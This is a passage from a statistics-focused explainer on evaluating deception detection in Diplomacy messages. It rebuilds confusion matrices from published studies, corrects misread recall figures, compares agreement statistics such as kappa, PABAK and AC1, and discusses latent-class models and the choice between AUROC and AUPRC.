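| False positive rate | 124 / 2,268 | 5.5% |
| Messages on which the labels match | 2,186 / 2,475 | 88.3% |
| Accuracy of calling every message true | 2,268 / 2,475 | 91.6% |

Recipients caught about one lie in five, and about one in four of their suspicions was right. Their likelihood ratio is 3.7, lower than the earlier estimate of 5.5, which assumed equal recall and precision and a lie prevalence of 5%. Lies made up 207 of 2,475 messages (8.4%) in these two games, 591 of 13,132 (4.5%) in the training games and, by Velutharambath and Klinger's counts, 887 of 17,289 (5.1%) in all twelve games. Kuwar and colleagues quote 4.5% for all 17,289 messages, but that is the figure for the training games.

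### What the unlabelled messages could change

The 2,475 messages probably exclude those that recipients didn't label. The validation and test games together contain 4,157 messages, and the test file makes up two thirds of the two files' combined size. If messages in both files are about equally long, the test games contain roughly 2,770 messages, about 300 more than the paper scores. According to Hugging Face, under 10% of the data is missing labels. If that holds for the test games, they contain at most 2,750 messages, of which up to 275 lack a recipient's label.

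Some of those 275 may be lies. If lies are as common among them as among the labelled messages, there are about 23. There can't be more than 89, since the twelve games contain 887 lies, of which 591 are in the training games and 207 are already in the matrix. Even 89 is unrealistic, because it would leave no lies at all for the validation game. The table shows what happens to the rates if all 275 count as believed, and what happens if a programming error counts them as suspected:

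| | Dropped | Believed, 23 lies | Believed, 89 lies | Suspected in error, 23 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42/207 = 20.3% | 42/230 = 18.3% | 42/296 = 14.2% | 65/230 = 28.3% |
| Precision | 42/166 = 25.3% | 42/166 = 25.3% | 42/166 = 25.3% | 65/441 = 14.7% |
| False positive rate | 124/2,268 = 5.5% | 124/2,520 = 4.9% | 124/2,454 = 5.1% | 376/2,520 = 14.9% |
| Labels match | 2,186/2,475 = 88.3% | 2,438/2,750 = 88.7% | 2,372/2,750 = 86.3% | 2,209/2,750 = 80.3% |

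Counting the unlabelled messages as believed can't affect precision, because it adds no suspected messages. It lowers recall by about two points in the more plausible case. The programming error distorts the results far more, nearly tripling the false positive rate while making recall look better. An evaluator can avoid guessing by reporting, alongside the matrix, how many of the unlabelled messages the senders marked as lies.

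### Finding the wrong denominator

The reconstructed matrix confirms that the 88.3% in the paper's sentence "Humans spot 88.3% of lies" is accuracy. Recall, the share of lies that recipients spotted, is 20.3%. The labels match for 2,186 of the 2,475 messages, and 2,144 of those matches are truthful messages that the recipient believed.

A reader could have found the error without rebuilding the whole matrix. If recipients had spotted 88.3% of 207 lies, they would have correctly suspected 183 messages, but they suspected only 166 in total. The F1 score is also inconsistent with that recall. With recall at 88.3%, an F1 of 22.5% would require a precision of about 13%, so recipients would have had to suspect more than 1,400 messages, over half the total, whereas the paper says they suspected only about 5%. A supposed recall close to the share of truthful messages, here 91.6%, is also suspicious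 because it may be accuracy, which tends to be near that share when lies and flags are both rare.

The same mistake can make detection look worse than it was. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people correctly identified "five lies (0.2%)" in messages from other people. The denominator is all 2,276 messages between people. Only 45 of those messages were lies, so recall was 5/45, or 11%. That is low, but it is more than fifty times the 0.2% a reader might take for recall. People suspected 162 messages, so precision was also low, at 5/162, or 3%.

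The choice of denominator also distorts a comparison in that study. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to Cicero in 3.7% of messages and to other people in 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one. The paper explains that both percentages are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, lies made up 5.3% for Cicero (273 of about 5,100) and 2.0% for people (45 of 2,276). This reduces the ratio to less than three to one.

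Published scores can be checked this way even without the counts. Banerjee and colleagues used recipients' labels as a human baseline for 915 messages from one of the two test games, and reported an F1 of 24.7% on lies and a macro F1 of 55.6%. If those scores come from a single matrix of 915 messages, the labels must disagree on about 210 of them, or 23%. The reconstructed matrix has only 289 disagreements in 2,475 messages, which would leave about 79 for the other 1,560, or 5%. The two groups may really differ that much, the baseline may have counted unlabelled messages as suspicions, or the scores may be averages over conversations. The four cell counts would be enough to tell which explanation is right.

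## Measuring agreement between two sources of labels

Diplomacy senders knew which of their messages were lies, so their labels could serve as the reference for judging recipients. Often nobody can ask the speaker, as when two annotators label the same transcripts or a developer compares a language model's labels with those of human reviewers. An evaluator can still measure how much the two sources agree, but agreement alone doesn't show that either is right. For example, two annotators who both trust a confident tone will agree on most messages and miss the same lies.

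Agreement is also hard to measure when lies are rare. Standard formulas for chance-corrected agreement give values from 0.16 to 0.86 on the Diplomacy test games, and statisticians have argued since 1990 about which to trust.

### When neither source is the reference

Recall and precision depend on which source of labels is the reference. With the senders' labels as the reference, recipients in the Diplomacy test games had a recall of 42/207 (20.3%) and a precision of 42/166 (25.3%). With the recipients' labels as the reference, recall is 25.3% and precision is 20.3%, and the false positive rate changes from 5.5% to 165/2,309 (7.1%).

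Peskov and colleagues also used the reversed comparison, training models to predict which messages recipients would suspect, with the recipient's label as the reference. They give no human baseline for that task, but using senders' labels as the predictions would give an F1 of 22.5%. This is the same F1 that recipients score at detecting lies, because F1 doesn't change when the two sources swap roles. All the agreement statistics below also stay the same, so they are suitable when there is no reason to trust one source over the other.

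### Agreement on lies and on truths

The formulas are shorter with a letter for each cell of the Diplomacy matrix, which the previous section rebuilt from published scores:

| | Recipient suspected | Recipient believed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked a lie | a = 42 | b = 165 |
| Sender marked truthful | c = 124 | d = 2,144 |

Observed agreement is the share of all N messages to which both sources give the same label:

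(a + d) / N = 2,186 / 2,475 = 88.3%.

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommend also measuring agreement on each label separately. The formulas are:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 84 / 373 = 0.23

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 4,288 / 4,577 = 0.94.

The two sources applied the label "lie" 373 times in total. For a randomly chosen "lie" label, there is a 23% chance that the other source also labeled the message a lie. For a randomly chosen "truthful" label, the chance that the other source gave the same label is 94%.

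Vanbelle and colleagues point out that observed agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted by the shares of "lie" and "truthful" labels. Here that is 7.5% of 0.23 plus 92.5% of 0.94. Agreement on lies contributes only 1.7 of the 88.3 percentage points, so observed agreement would still be nearly 87% if the two sources never agreed on a lie but agreed on truths as well as they do now.

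Some papers instead use the Jaccard coefficient, a / (a + b + c), which here is 42 of the 331 messages that at least one source labeled a lie, or 0.13. It carries the same information as positive agreement, since each can be calculated from the other. Vanbelle and colleagues found that one often-cited paper on fetal heart monitoring called it "the proportion of agreement", which most readers would take to mean the 88.3%.

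### Correcting for chance

Even two sources that label at random will agree on some messages. Chance-corrected statistics compare observed agreement with the agreement that some model of chance predicts:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The common statistics differ only in how they calculate this expected agreement.

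Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected if each source labeled the same number of messages as lies but chose them at random. The senders labeled 207 of the 2,475 messages as lies and the recipients labeled 166, so by chance both would label 207 × 166 / 2,475, or about 14 messages, as lies. Both would label about 2,116 as truthful, which brings the expected matches to about 2,130, or 86.1%. The actual labels match on 2,186 messages, 56 more than expected. Perfect agreement would give 2,475 − 2,130 = 345 more than expected, so kappa is 56 / 345, or 0.16.

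Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreements. The two sources disagreed on 289 messages, which is 84% of the 345 disagreements expected from random labels.

Scott's pi uses one rate of calling messages lies for both sources, the average of their two rates. That average is 373 / 4,950, or 7.5%. Expected agreement is 0.075² + 0.925², again 86.1%, and pi is also 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pooled rate with a small correction for finite samples. With 4,950 labels, the correction changes only the fourth decimal place.

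The prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) replaces these rates with 50%, so the expected agreement is always 50%. PABAK therefore depends only on the observed agreement and adds no information to it. Here, the observed agreement is 0.883, so PABAK is 2 × 0.883 − 1, or 0.77.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses a more elaborate model, in which raters are certain about some items and label the rest by tossing a fair coin. They can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and they do so on half of those items. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positive labels. The estimate is highest, at 100%, when labels split evenly, and falls towards zero when nearly all labels are the same. For Diplomacy it is 28%. Half of this, 14%, is the expected chance agreement, so AC1 is (0.883 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139), or 0.86.

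| Statistic | Model of chance | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each source keeps its own rate of lies | 86.1% | 0.16 |
| Scott's pi | both sources share the average rate | 86.1% | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as Scott's pi, for a finite sample | 86.1% | 0.16 |
| PABAK | fair coins for every message | 50% | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | fair coins for an estimated 28% of messages | 13.9% | 0.86 |

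Whether 0.86 is a good score depends on what a poor one would look like. The next table keeps the two lie counts at 207 and 166 and changes only how many messages they share:

| | No shared lies | Random overlap | Actual overlap | Every suspicion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages both call lies | 0 | 14 | 42 | 166 |
| Observed agreement | 84.9% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Positive agreement | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
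| Cohen's kappa | −0.08 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

If recipients had assigned their suspicions at random, AC1 would have been 0.84, and if they had suspected only truthful messages, it would have been 0.82. The actual value of 0.86 is close to the bottom of the range, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell.

The texting study gives almost the same results. Of the students' 2,341 messages, 219 were lies, 192 were suspected of being lies, and 47 were both. These counts, recovered earlier, give a positive agreement of 0.23, a kappa of 0.15 and an AC1 of 0.84.

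### The dispute over kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti started the dispute in 1990 with a pair of papers titled *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They described two paradoxes. When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though observed agreement is high. Kappa can also rise when two raters differ more in how often they use each label. The Diplomacy table shows the first paradox. The second would appear if all 289 disagreements were messages that only the sender called lies. The sender would have marked 331 lies and the recipient would have suspected 42. Observed agreement would still be 88.3% and positive agreement 0.23, but kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. Scott's pi would stay at 0.16 because its estimate of chance agreement depends only on the average of the two raters' rates.

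In the companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting positive and negative agreement separately, so that readers could see which label caused the trouble. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) instead split kappa into parts. Their prevalence index is (a − d) / N, which is −0.85 for Diplomacy, and their bias index is (b − c) / N, or 0.02. Kappa then follows from PABAK:

kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²).

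If the prevalence and bias indices are both zero, kappa equals PABAK. For Diplomacy the bias index is negligible, so nearly all of the difference between kappa (0.16) and PABAK (0.77) comes from the rarity of lies. Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to publish both indices with kappa, but researchers often quote PABAK without them.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1 as a more stable replacement for Cohen's kappa. AC1 became popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Some researchers have since faced criticism for still using kappa.

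Werner Vach replied to kappa's critics in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005). He argued that the dependence is not a fault, because it follows from kappa's purpose. When nearly every label is "truthful", two sources can easily reach high agreement, so a statistic that corrects for chance should be lower for the same rate of agreement.

The detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% makes a good test of this argument. Its error rates are the same in both columns below, and only the share of lies differs:

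| | 50% lies | 1% lies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Observed agreement | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Positive agreement | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| PABAK | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti's complaint is partly fair. A kappa of 0.25 doesn't mean that this detector is worse than one with a kappa of 0.85 on another set, so researchers shouldn't compare kappas across sets with very different shares of lies. But the drop in kappa does reflect a real loss, because the detector's labels identify lies less reliably in the set with few lies. PABAK and AC1 both rise there even though precision falls sharply.

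A low kappa doesn't always result from lies being rare, though. If half of the Diplomacy messages had been lies and the recipients' recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, kappa would have been 0.15, slightly lower than the actual value. Kappa would have been low however common lies were, because recipients missed most of them.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, extend the argument by examining the formula for AC1. The term 2π(1 − π), which Gwet called the probability of chance agreement, is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate π will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In the Diplomacy figures, AC1's expected agreement is 13.9%, which is 100% minus Scott's 86.1%. As labels become more lopsided, expected disagreement shrinks and AC1 rises, while kappa falls.

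In Vach and Gerke's extreme example, two raters each call 90% of items positive and never agree on a negative one. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. This gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

Gwet argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true value" defined within his own model of coin-tossing raters, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it than kappa. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role. As in Gwet's model, real annotators are sure of some messages and guess at others. But the data don't show who guessed, and AC1 assumes that guessing almost disappears when one label is rare. With lies the opposite seems more likely, because annotators who have no idea whether a message is a lie usually call it truthful.

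Verbal scales make the confusion worse. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect". On their scale, agreement between the Diplomacy labels is slight by kappa, substantial by PABAK and almost perfect by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 when a disease is rare but warns against applying these names to AC1. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using them for any statistic, because the agreement a study needs depends on its purpose and the names ignore sampling error.

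### Positive agreement is the F1 score

Positive agreement has the same formula as the F1 score, so both are 0.225 for the Diplomacy recipients. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) proves more generally that, for a group of experts, the average F1 equals positive agreement when each expert in turn serves as the reference for each other expert.

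In some studies, nobody can count the negatives. If two annotators highlight deceptive phrases in a transcript, they can count the phrases that both highlighted (a) and those that only one highlighted (b and c), but the number that neither highlighted (d) depends on how one divides the text. Observed agreement and kappa can't be calculated without d, but positive agreement can, because it uses only a, b and c.

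Hripcsak and Rothschild also showed that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of negatives grows. The algebra takes two steps. Written with the four cells, Cohen's kappa is

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

If we divide the numerator and denominator by d, the terms that did not contain d approach zero as d grows. This leaves 2a / [(a + b) + (a + c)], or 2a / (2a + b + c), which is positive agreement. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for a classifier that makes only one kind of error.

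Kappa is 0.163 in the Diplomacy table. If the number of messages that both sources label truthful (d) were ten times as large and the other three cells were unchanged, kappa would be 0.219. If d were a hundred times as large, kappa would be 0.225, which equals positive agreement to three decimal places. If d were 487, kappa would be zero. An evaluator can therefore lower kappa by removing short, obviously harmless messages before computing it, without changing any disputed labels.

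Kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal when lies are very rare, which weakens the case for treating a low kappa as a paradox. Correcting for chance makes little difference at such rates, because two sources labeling at random would hardly ever call the same message a lie. The correction still matters at moderate rates. For example, if two sources each called half of all messages lies at random, positive agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.

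### A reported agreement of 75%

Developers of language models often give a single percentage as evidence that an automated grader can replace human reviewers. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, OpenAI measured how often its models made factual errors by using a language model with web access to extract claims from their answers and check them. People independently assessed the extracted claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

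The unit here is a claim and the rare label is "false", but the arithmetic is the same as for lies. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the claims each source called false, and 75% agreement can mean very different things depending on those shares. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 claims:

| | Both call 50% false | Both call 15% false | Grader calls 30% false, people 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
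| Both say false | 375 | 25 | 75 |
| Only the grader says false | 125 | 125 | 225 |
| Only people say false | 125 | 125 | 25 |
| Both say true | 375 | 725 | 675 |
| Positive agreement | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

If two sources agree on 75% of 1,000 claims and each calls half of them false, they agree on three quarters of the claims that each calls false. If each calls only 15% false, they both call the same 25 claims false, barely more than the 22.5 expected from random labels at those rates. Vach and Gerke note that two raters with rates of 15% must agree on at least 70% of items, so 75% agreement would be near the minimum. Every disagreement requires one source to call the claim false, so if the sources disagree on 25% of claims, their shares of false claims must add up to at least 25%.

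OpenAI staff also inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than people did. This points towards the last column, where the grader calls more claims false, and is a good reason not to treat the human labels as the reference. But inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both sources missed. The people also saw only claims that the grader had extracted, so an error in a claim it failed to extract would not appear in any cell.

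Like the earlier percentage, the 86.4% agreement between hand-made and automated labels in the MASK benchmark doesn't show how well the two sources agreed on the cases that matter most. Both teams could show this by publishing the counts for each combination of labels.

### What to report

An evaluator should publish the four cells first, because all of the statistics above can be calculated from them. The number of lies each source labeled comes next, since these counts explain most of the surprising values of kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues likewise call it essential to report each observer's share of positive results. Positive and negative agreement then show where the sources agree. One chance-corrected statistic, chosen in advance and reported with an interval, shows how much of the agreement goes beyond chance.

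The name of the statistic should include its model of chance, because "kappa" can refer to several of the statistics in the table. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which allows the two sources to use a label at different rates, when the same two sources label every message. They recommend the pooled version when different annotators label different messages, since no annotator then has a rate for the whole set.

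The R package irrCAC computes Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 from one table, so analysts may be tempted to report whichever is highest. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that several common programs calculate the standard error of kappa as though the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the confidence interval too narrow.

The confidence interval matters more when lies are rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens point out in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa typically has a large standard error when one class is much more common than the other. A few messages can change kappa a lot. If the Diplomacy recipients had caught ten more lies, observed agreement would have risen only from 88.3% to 88.7%, but kappa from 0.16 to 0.21.

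A full report for the Diplomacy test games would take only a few lines. Senders marked 207 of 2,475 messages as lies, and recipients suspected 166. The two labels agreed on 42 lies and 2,144 non-lies, while 165 messages were marked only by the sender and 124 were suspected only by the recipient. Positive agreement was 0.23 and negative agreement was 0.94. Cohen's kappa was 0.16, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.22. That interval assumes independent messages, but these came from only two games with the same players throughout, so the true uncertainty is larger.

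With more than two annotators, average agreement can hide one who labels differently from the rest. Vanbelle and colleagues reanalyse an example where five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart traces. Four of them each called between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and the fifth called 60% abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agreed on 73% of traces on average, and the multi-rater version of Cohen's kappa was 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, these figures were 88% and 0.75. A table of agreement for every pair makes such an annotator obvious. Fleiss' kappa, the usual choice for panels, extends Scott's pi instead of Cohen's kappa, so it doesn't account for some annotators labelling more statements as lies than others do.

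### Adjudication and latent-class models

To get error rates, an evaluator needs more than agreement. The obvious approach is adjudication, in which a third person decides the disputed cases. This works if that person has better evidence than the original sources had, such as the sender's own account or a record of what the sender did next, but someone with only the same text just adds a third opinion.

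Adjudicators should also see some of the messages on which the sources agree, without being told which these are. If two annotators had produced the Diplomacy table, adjudicators who reviewed only the 289 disagreements would not see the 2,144 messages that both annotators called truthful. If 1% of these were lies, both annotators would have missed about 21 lies, and any recall calculated without them would be too high.

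Without better evidence, a latent-class model can sometimes estimate the error rates. The "latent" class is the true status of each message, which no one observes. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a method for several observers that starts from a rough guess about which items are positive, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the prevalence and each observer's error rates. The method then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is positive, giving more weight to more reliable observers. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

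Two sources and one set of messages aren't enough for this. There are five unknowns, namely the prevalence, two recalls and two false positive rates, but a two-by-two table with a fixed total provides only three independent numbers. Very different stories can therefore fit the same table. Each column below reproduces the Diplomacy cells, apart from rounding:

| | Senders always right | Recipients always right | Both fallible |
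|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of lies | 8.4% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Senders' recall | 100% | 25% | 83% |
| Senders' false positive rate | 0% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| Recipients' recall | 20% | 100% | 81% |
| Recipients' false positive rate | 5.5% | 0% | 5.2% |

In the last column, both sources catch more than 80% of the lies, but kappa is still 0.16. There is good reason to prefer the first column for Diplomacy, because senders knew whether they were lying. If the two sources are annotators reading a transcript, the table alone gives no reason to prefer one column over another.

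Hui and Walter (1980) showed that adding a second group with a different prevalence can determine the error rates. Two tables provide six independent numbers, and there are six unknowns if each source has the same error rates in both groups. The Diplomacy training games illustrate this. Senders marked 4.5% of the messages in those games as lies, and Peskov and colleagues report that recipients suspected 566, or 4.3%. A sender with a false positive rate of 7.1% or 6.8% would mark at least roughly that share of messages as lies, even in a game without any. Both rates are above 4.5%, which rules out the last two columns if error rates stay constant.

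With a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 5.5%, recipients in the training games would have suspected about 6.1% of messages, but they suspected only 4.3%. Missing recipient labels could explain some of the gap, but if under a tenth of messages lack one, the corrected figure is still below 5%. The recipients in the training games were probably less suspicious than those in the test games. Hui and Walter's method would apply the same error rates to both groups, so it could give precise but wrong answers.

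Both methods also assume that the sources make their errors independently among messages with the same true label. The Diplomacy paper allows a partial check of this assumption for recipients and its best model. Recipients caught 42 of the 207 lies and the model caught 38. If their successes were independent, they would have caught about eight of the same lies. They caught ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recipients and the model may have relied on partly different evidence, since recipients could compare information with other players.

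Two language models with similar training are less likely to pass this check. If both label the same convincing lies as truthful, a latent-class model will treat those lies as truthful messages and overestimate the recall of both. Adding a third source gives just enough numbers to estimate every error rate in a single group (seven numbers for seven unknowns), with none left to test for shared errors. An evaluator who suspects shared errors needs at least some messages whose senders can say whether they lied.

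## Choosing the measures and the threshold

An evaluator who trusts the reference labels can measure a detector's performance against them in many ways, and when lies are rare, the choice of measure can determine which detector looks best. Some measures apply to a fixed set of flags, while others apply to the suspicion scores behind the flags and don't require a threshold. Anyone using the detector has to choose a threshold, and the best choice depends on how much harm a missed lie or a false alarm would do and on how many flags people have time to read.

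### Scores for a fixed set of flags

The table gives six common scores for the detector used earlier, which has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the scores of a detector that never flags anything.

| Score | 50% lies | 5% lies | 1% lies | No flags, 1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
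| F1 on lies | 0.923 | 0.632 | 0.263 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.618 | 0.497 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.925 | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.851 | 0.639 | 0.360 | undefined |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It corrects the main fault of accuracy, because a detector that flags nothing or everything always scores 0.5. But balanced accuracy is 0.925 in all three columns, even though 95% of the flags are right in the first column and only 15% in the third.

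F1 on lies falls when precision falls, and it doesn't count truthful messages that the detector left unflagged. Macro F1 is the average of F1 on lies and F1 on truthful messages. The second is close to 1 for almost any detector that flags few messages, so a detector that flags nothing still scores nearly 0.5. Weighted F1 weights the two scores by how common each label is. When 1% of messages are lies, F1 on lies gets only 1% of the weight, so a detector that flags nothing can outscore one that catches lies.

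The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between flags and labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. If q is the flagged share, it equals

(recall − false positive rate) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

The first factor doesn't depend on prevalence. The second is 1 when the detector flags as many messages as there are lies, and it shrinks as the number of flags rises above the number of lies. At 1% prevalence this detector flags 5.85% of messages, so the second factor is 0.42 and the correlation is 0.85 × 0.42, or 0.36.

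Of the six scores, only balanced accuracy stays the same when prevalence changes and error rates do not. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example in which accuracy also stays the same. They evaluate a classifier with 60% recall and 60% specificity on two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and one with five. Accuracy is 0.6 on both sets, while precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. Accuracy stays the same there only because recall equals specificity, which makes Park and Levine's line flat.

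Classifiers that behave very differently can also get similar scores on a single measure. Kuwar and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.60 for PU-Lie, their small classifier for Diplomacy messages, and no other measure of how well it detects lies. A classifier that flagged no messages as lies would score about 0.49. Two of the six models they compared with PU-Lie scored 0.39 and 0.49, so by this measure neither was better than flagging nothing.

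Suppose that 500 of 10,000 messages are lies. A detector that flags 250 messages, 86 of them correctly, has a recall of 17%, a precision of 34% and a macro F1 of 0.60. A detector that flags 2,000 messages, 375 of them correctly, has a recall of 75% and a precision of 19%, but the two have the same macro F1. Kuwar and colleagues argue that a missed lie is usually worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to prefer the second detector. Readers can't tell from PU-Lie's published score which of the two it resembles.

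### Scores for a whole ranking

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random lie gets a more suspicious score than a random truthful message. This is the "accuracy index" from the polygraph example. Because AUROC compares one lie with one truthful message at a time, it doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

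A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under this curve (AUPRC). To calculate it, an evaluator ranks the messages from most to least suspicious, finds the precision of flagging everything down to each lie, and averages those values. A random ordering gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so 0.10 is a weak result when 5% of messages are lies and a strong one when 0.1% are.

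Ten messages are enough to see how the two areas differ. Suppose two of the ten are lies, ranked second and eighth.

| Ranks of the two lies | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.625 | 0.393 |

Moving either lie up one place puts it above one more truthful message, so one more of the 16 pairs is ranked correctly and AUROC rises by 1/16. Average precision rises by 0.25 if the higher lie moves from second to first, but by less than 0.02 if the lower one moves from eighth to seventh.

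A third approach is to fix the false positive rate, say at 1%, and report the recall at that threshold. This recall doesn't change with prevalence either, and it describes a threshold someone might use. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the two rates with the earlier formula. AUROC doesn't allow this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half of the truthful messages.

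### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that evaluators should prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare. They simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on both ROC curves, a classifier found 500 positives, with 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision therefore fell from about 75% to 25%.

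They also retested five programs that search for microRNA genes, using 13,555 candidates from a worm genome, of which 111 (0.8%) were real. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area of 0.054 under its precision-recall curve. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106, so the choice of curve reversed their order. Of the 33 studies with large imbalanced datasets that Saito and Rehmsmeier reviewed, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

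This advice has since become a rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), rejects the rule. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that researchers often state it without a citation or cite papers that don't argue for it.

Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of the false positive rate that results from setting the threshold at the score of each lie:

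AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate / flagged share).

In the ten-message example, the false positive rates at the two lies are 1/8 and 6/8, and the flagged shares are 2/10 and 8/10. The formulas give an AUROC of 0.563 and an AUPRC of 0.375, as in the first row of the table. Because p is fixed for a given dataset, the only difference between the measures that matters when comparing two detectors on the same messages is that AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the flagged share. This gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the flagged share is small. The paper's second theorem proves that the pattern in the ten-message table holds for any ranking. Correcting a swapped pair of neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC wherever the pair is, but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair ranks.

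McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used, not on the class imbalance. If false alarms are especially harmful, errors among the highest-scoring statements matter most, and AUPRC is suitable. If missed lies are especially harmful, the errors that matter are lies with low scores, to which AUPRC gives the least weight. If the detector's use is not yet known, there is no reason to favour one error over another, which supports using AUROC.

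They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly kept whichever small change to the scores most improved the chosen measure. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, whereas selecting by AUPRC improved it mostly in the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made it worse in the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence and closer to this pattern when prevalence differed. A developer who selects a lie detector by AUPRC could likewise end up with one that works well on habitual liars and poorly on people who seldom lie.

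The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a reader can't see from an AUROC of 0.886 that nearly all the flags will be wrong. That is a reason to publish precision at the expected prevalence, but not to rank detectors by AUPRC. One of their own results supports McDermott and colleagues on the second point. Two of their simulated classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one was better at the top of the ranking. The precision-recall curves favoured that one in both the balanced and imbalanced sets, so imbalance was not the cause. When reviewers read only the most suspicious messages, average precision emphasises the right errors, provided the detectors are compared on the same messages. It would be a poor guide for someone who has to catch nearly every lie.

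### Twenty flags or 455

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, compared two very different detectors on 1,000 Diplomacy messages, of which 80 were lies. Several of these researchers had also run the games between people and Cicero described earlier, and they used Cicero to build their detector, CTRL-D. Cicero includes a value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. When a message proposes moves, CTRL-D uses these estimates to calculate three quantities:

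- the bait, which is what the recipient would gain from the proposal if the sender kept the promise
- the switch, which is what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- the edge, which is what the sender would gain if the recipient complied.

A small neural network combines them with a numerical representation of the text to decide whether the message is a lie.

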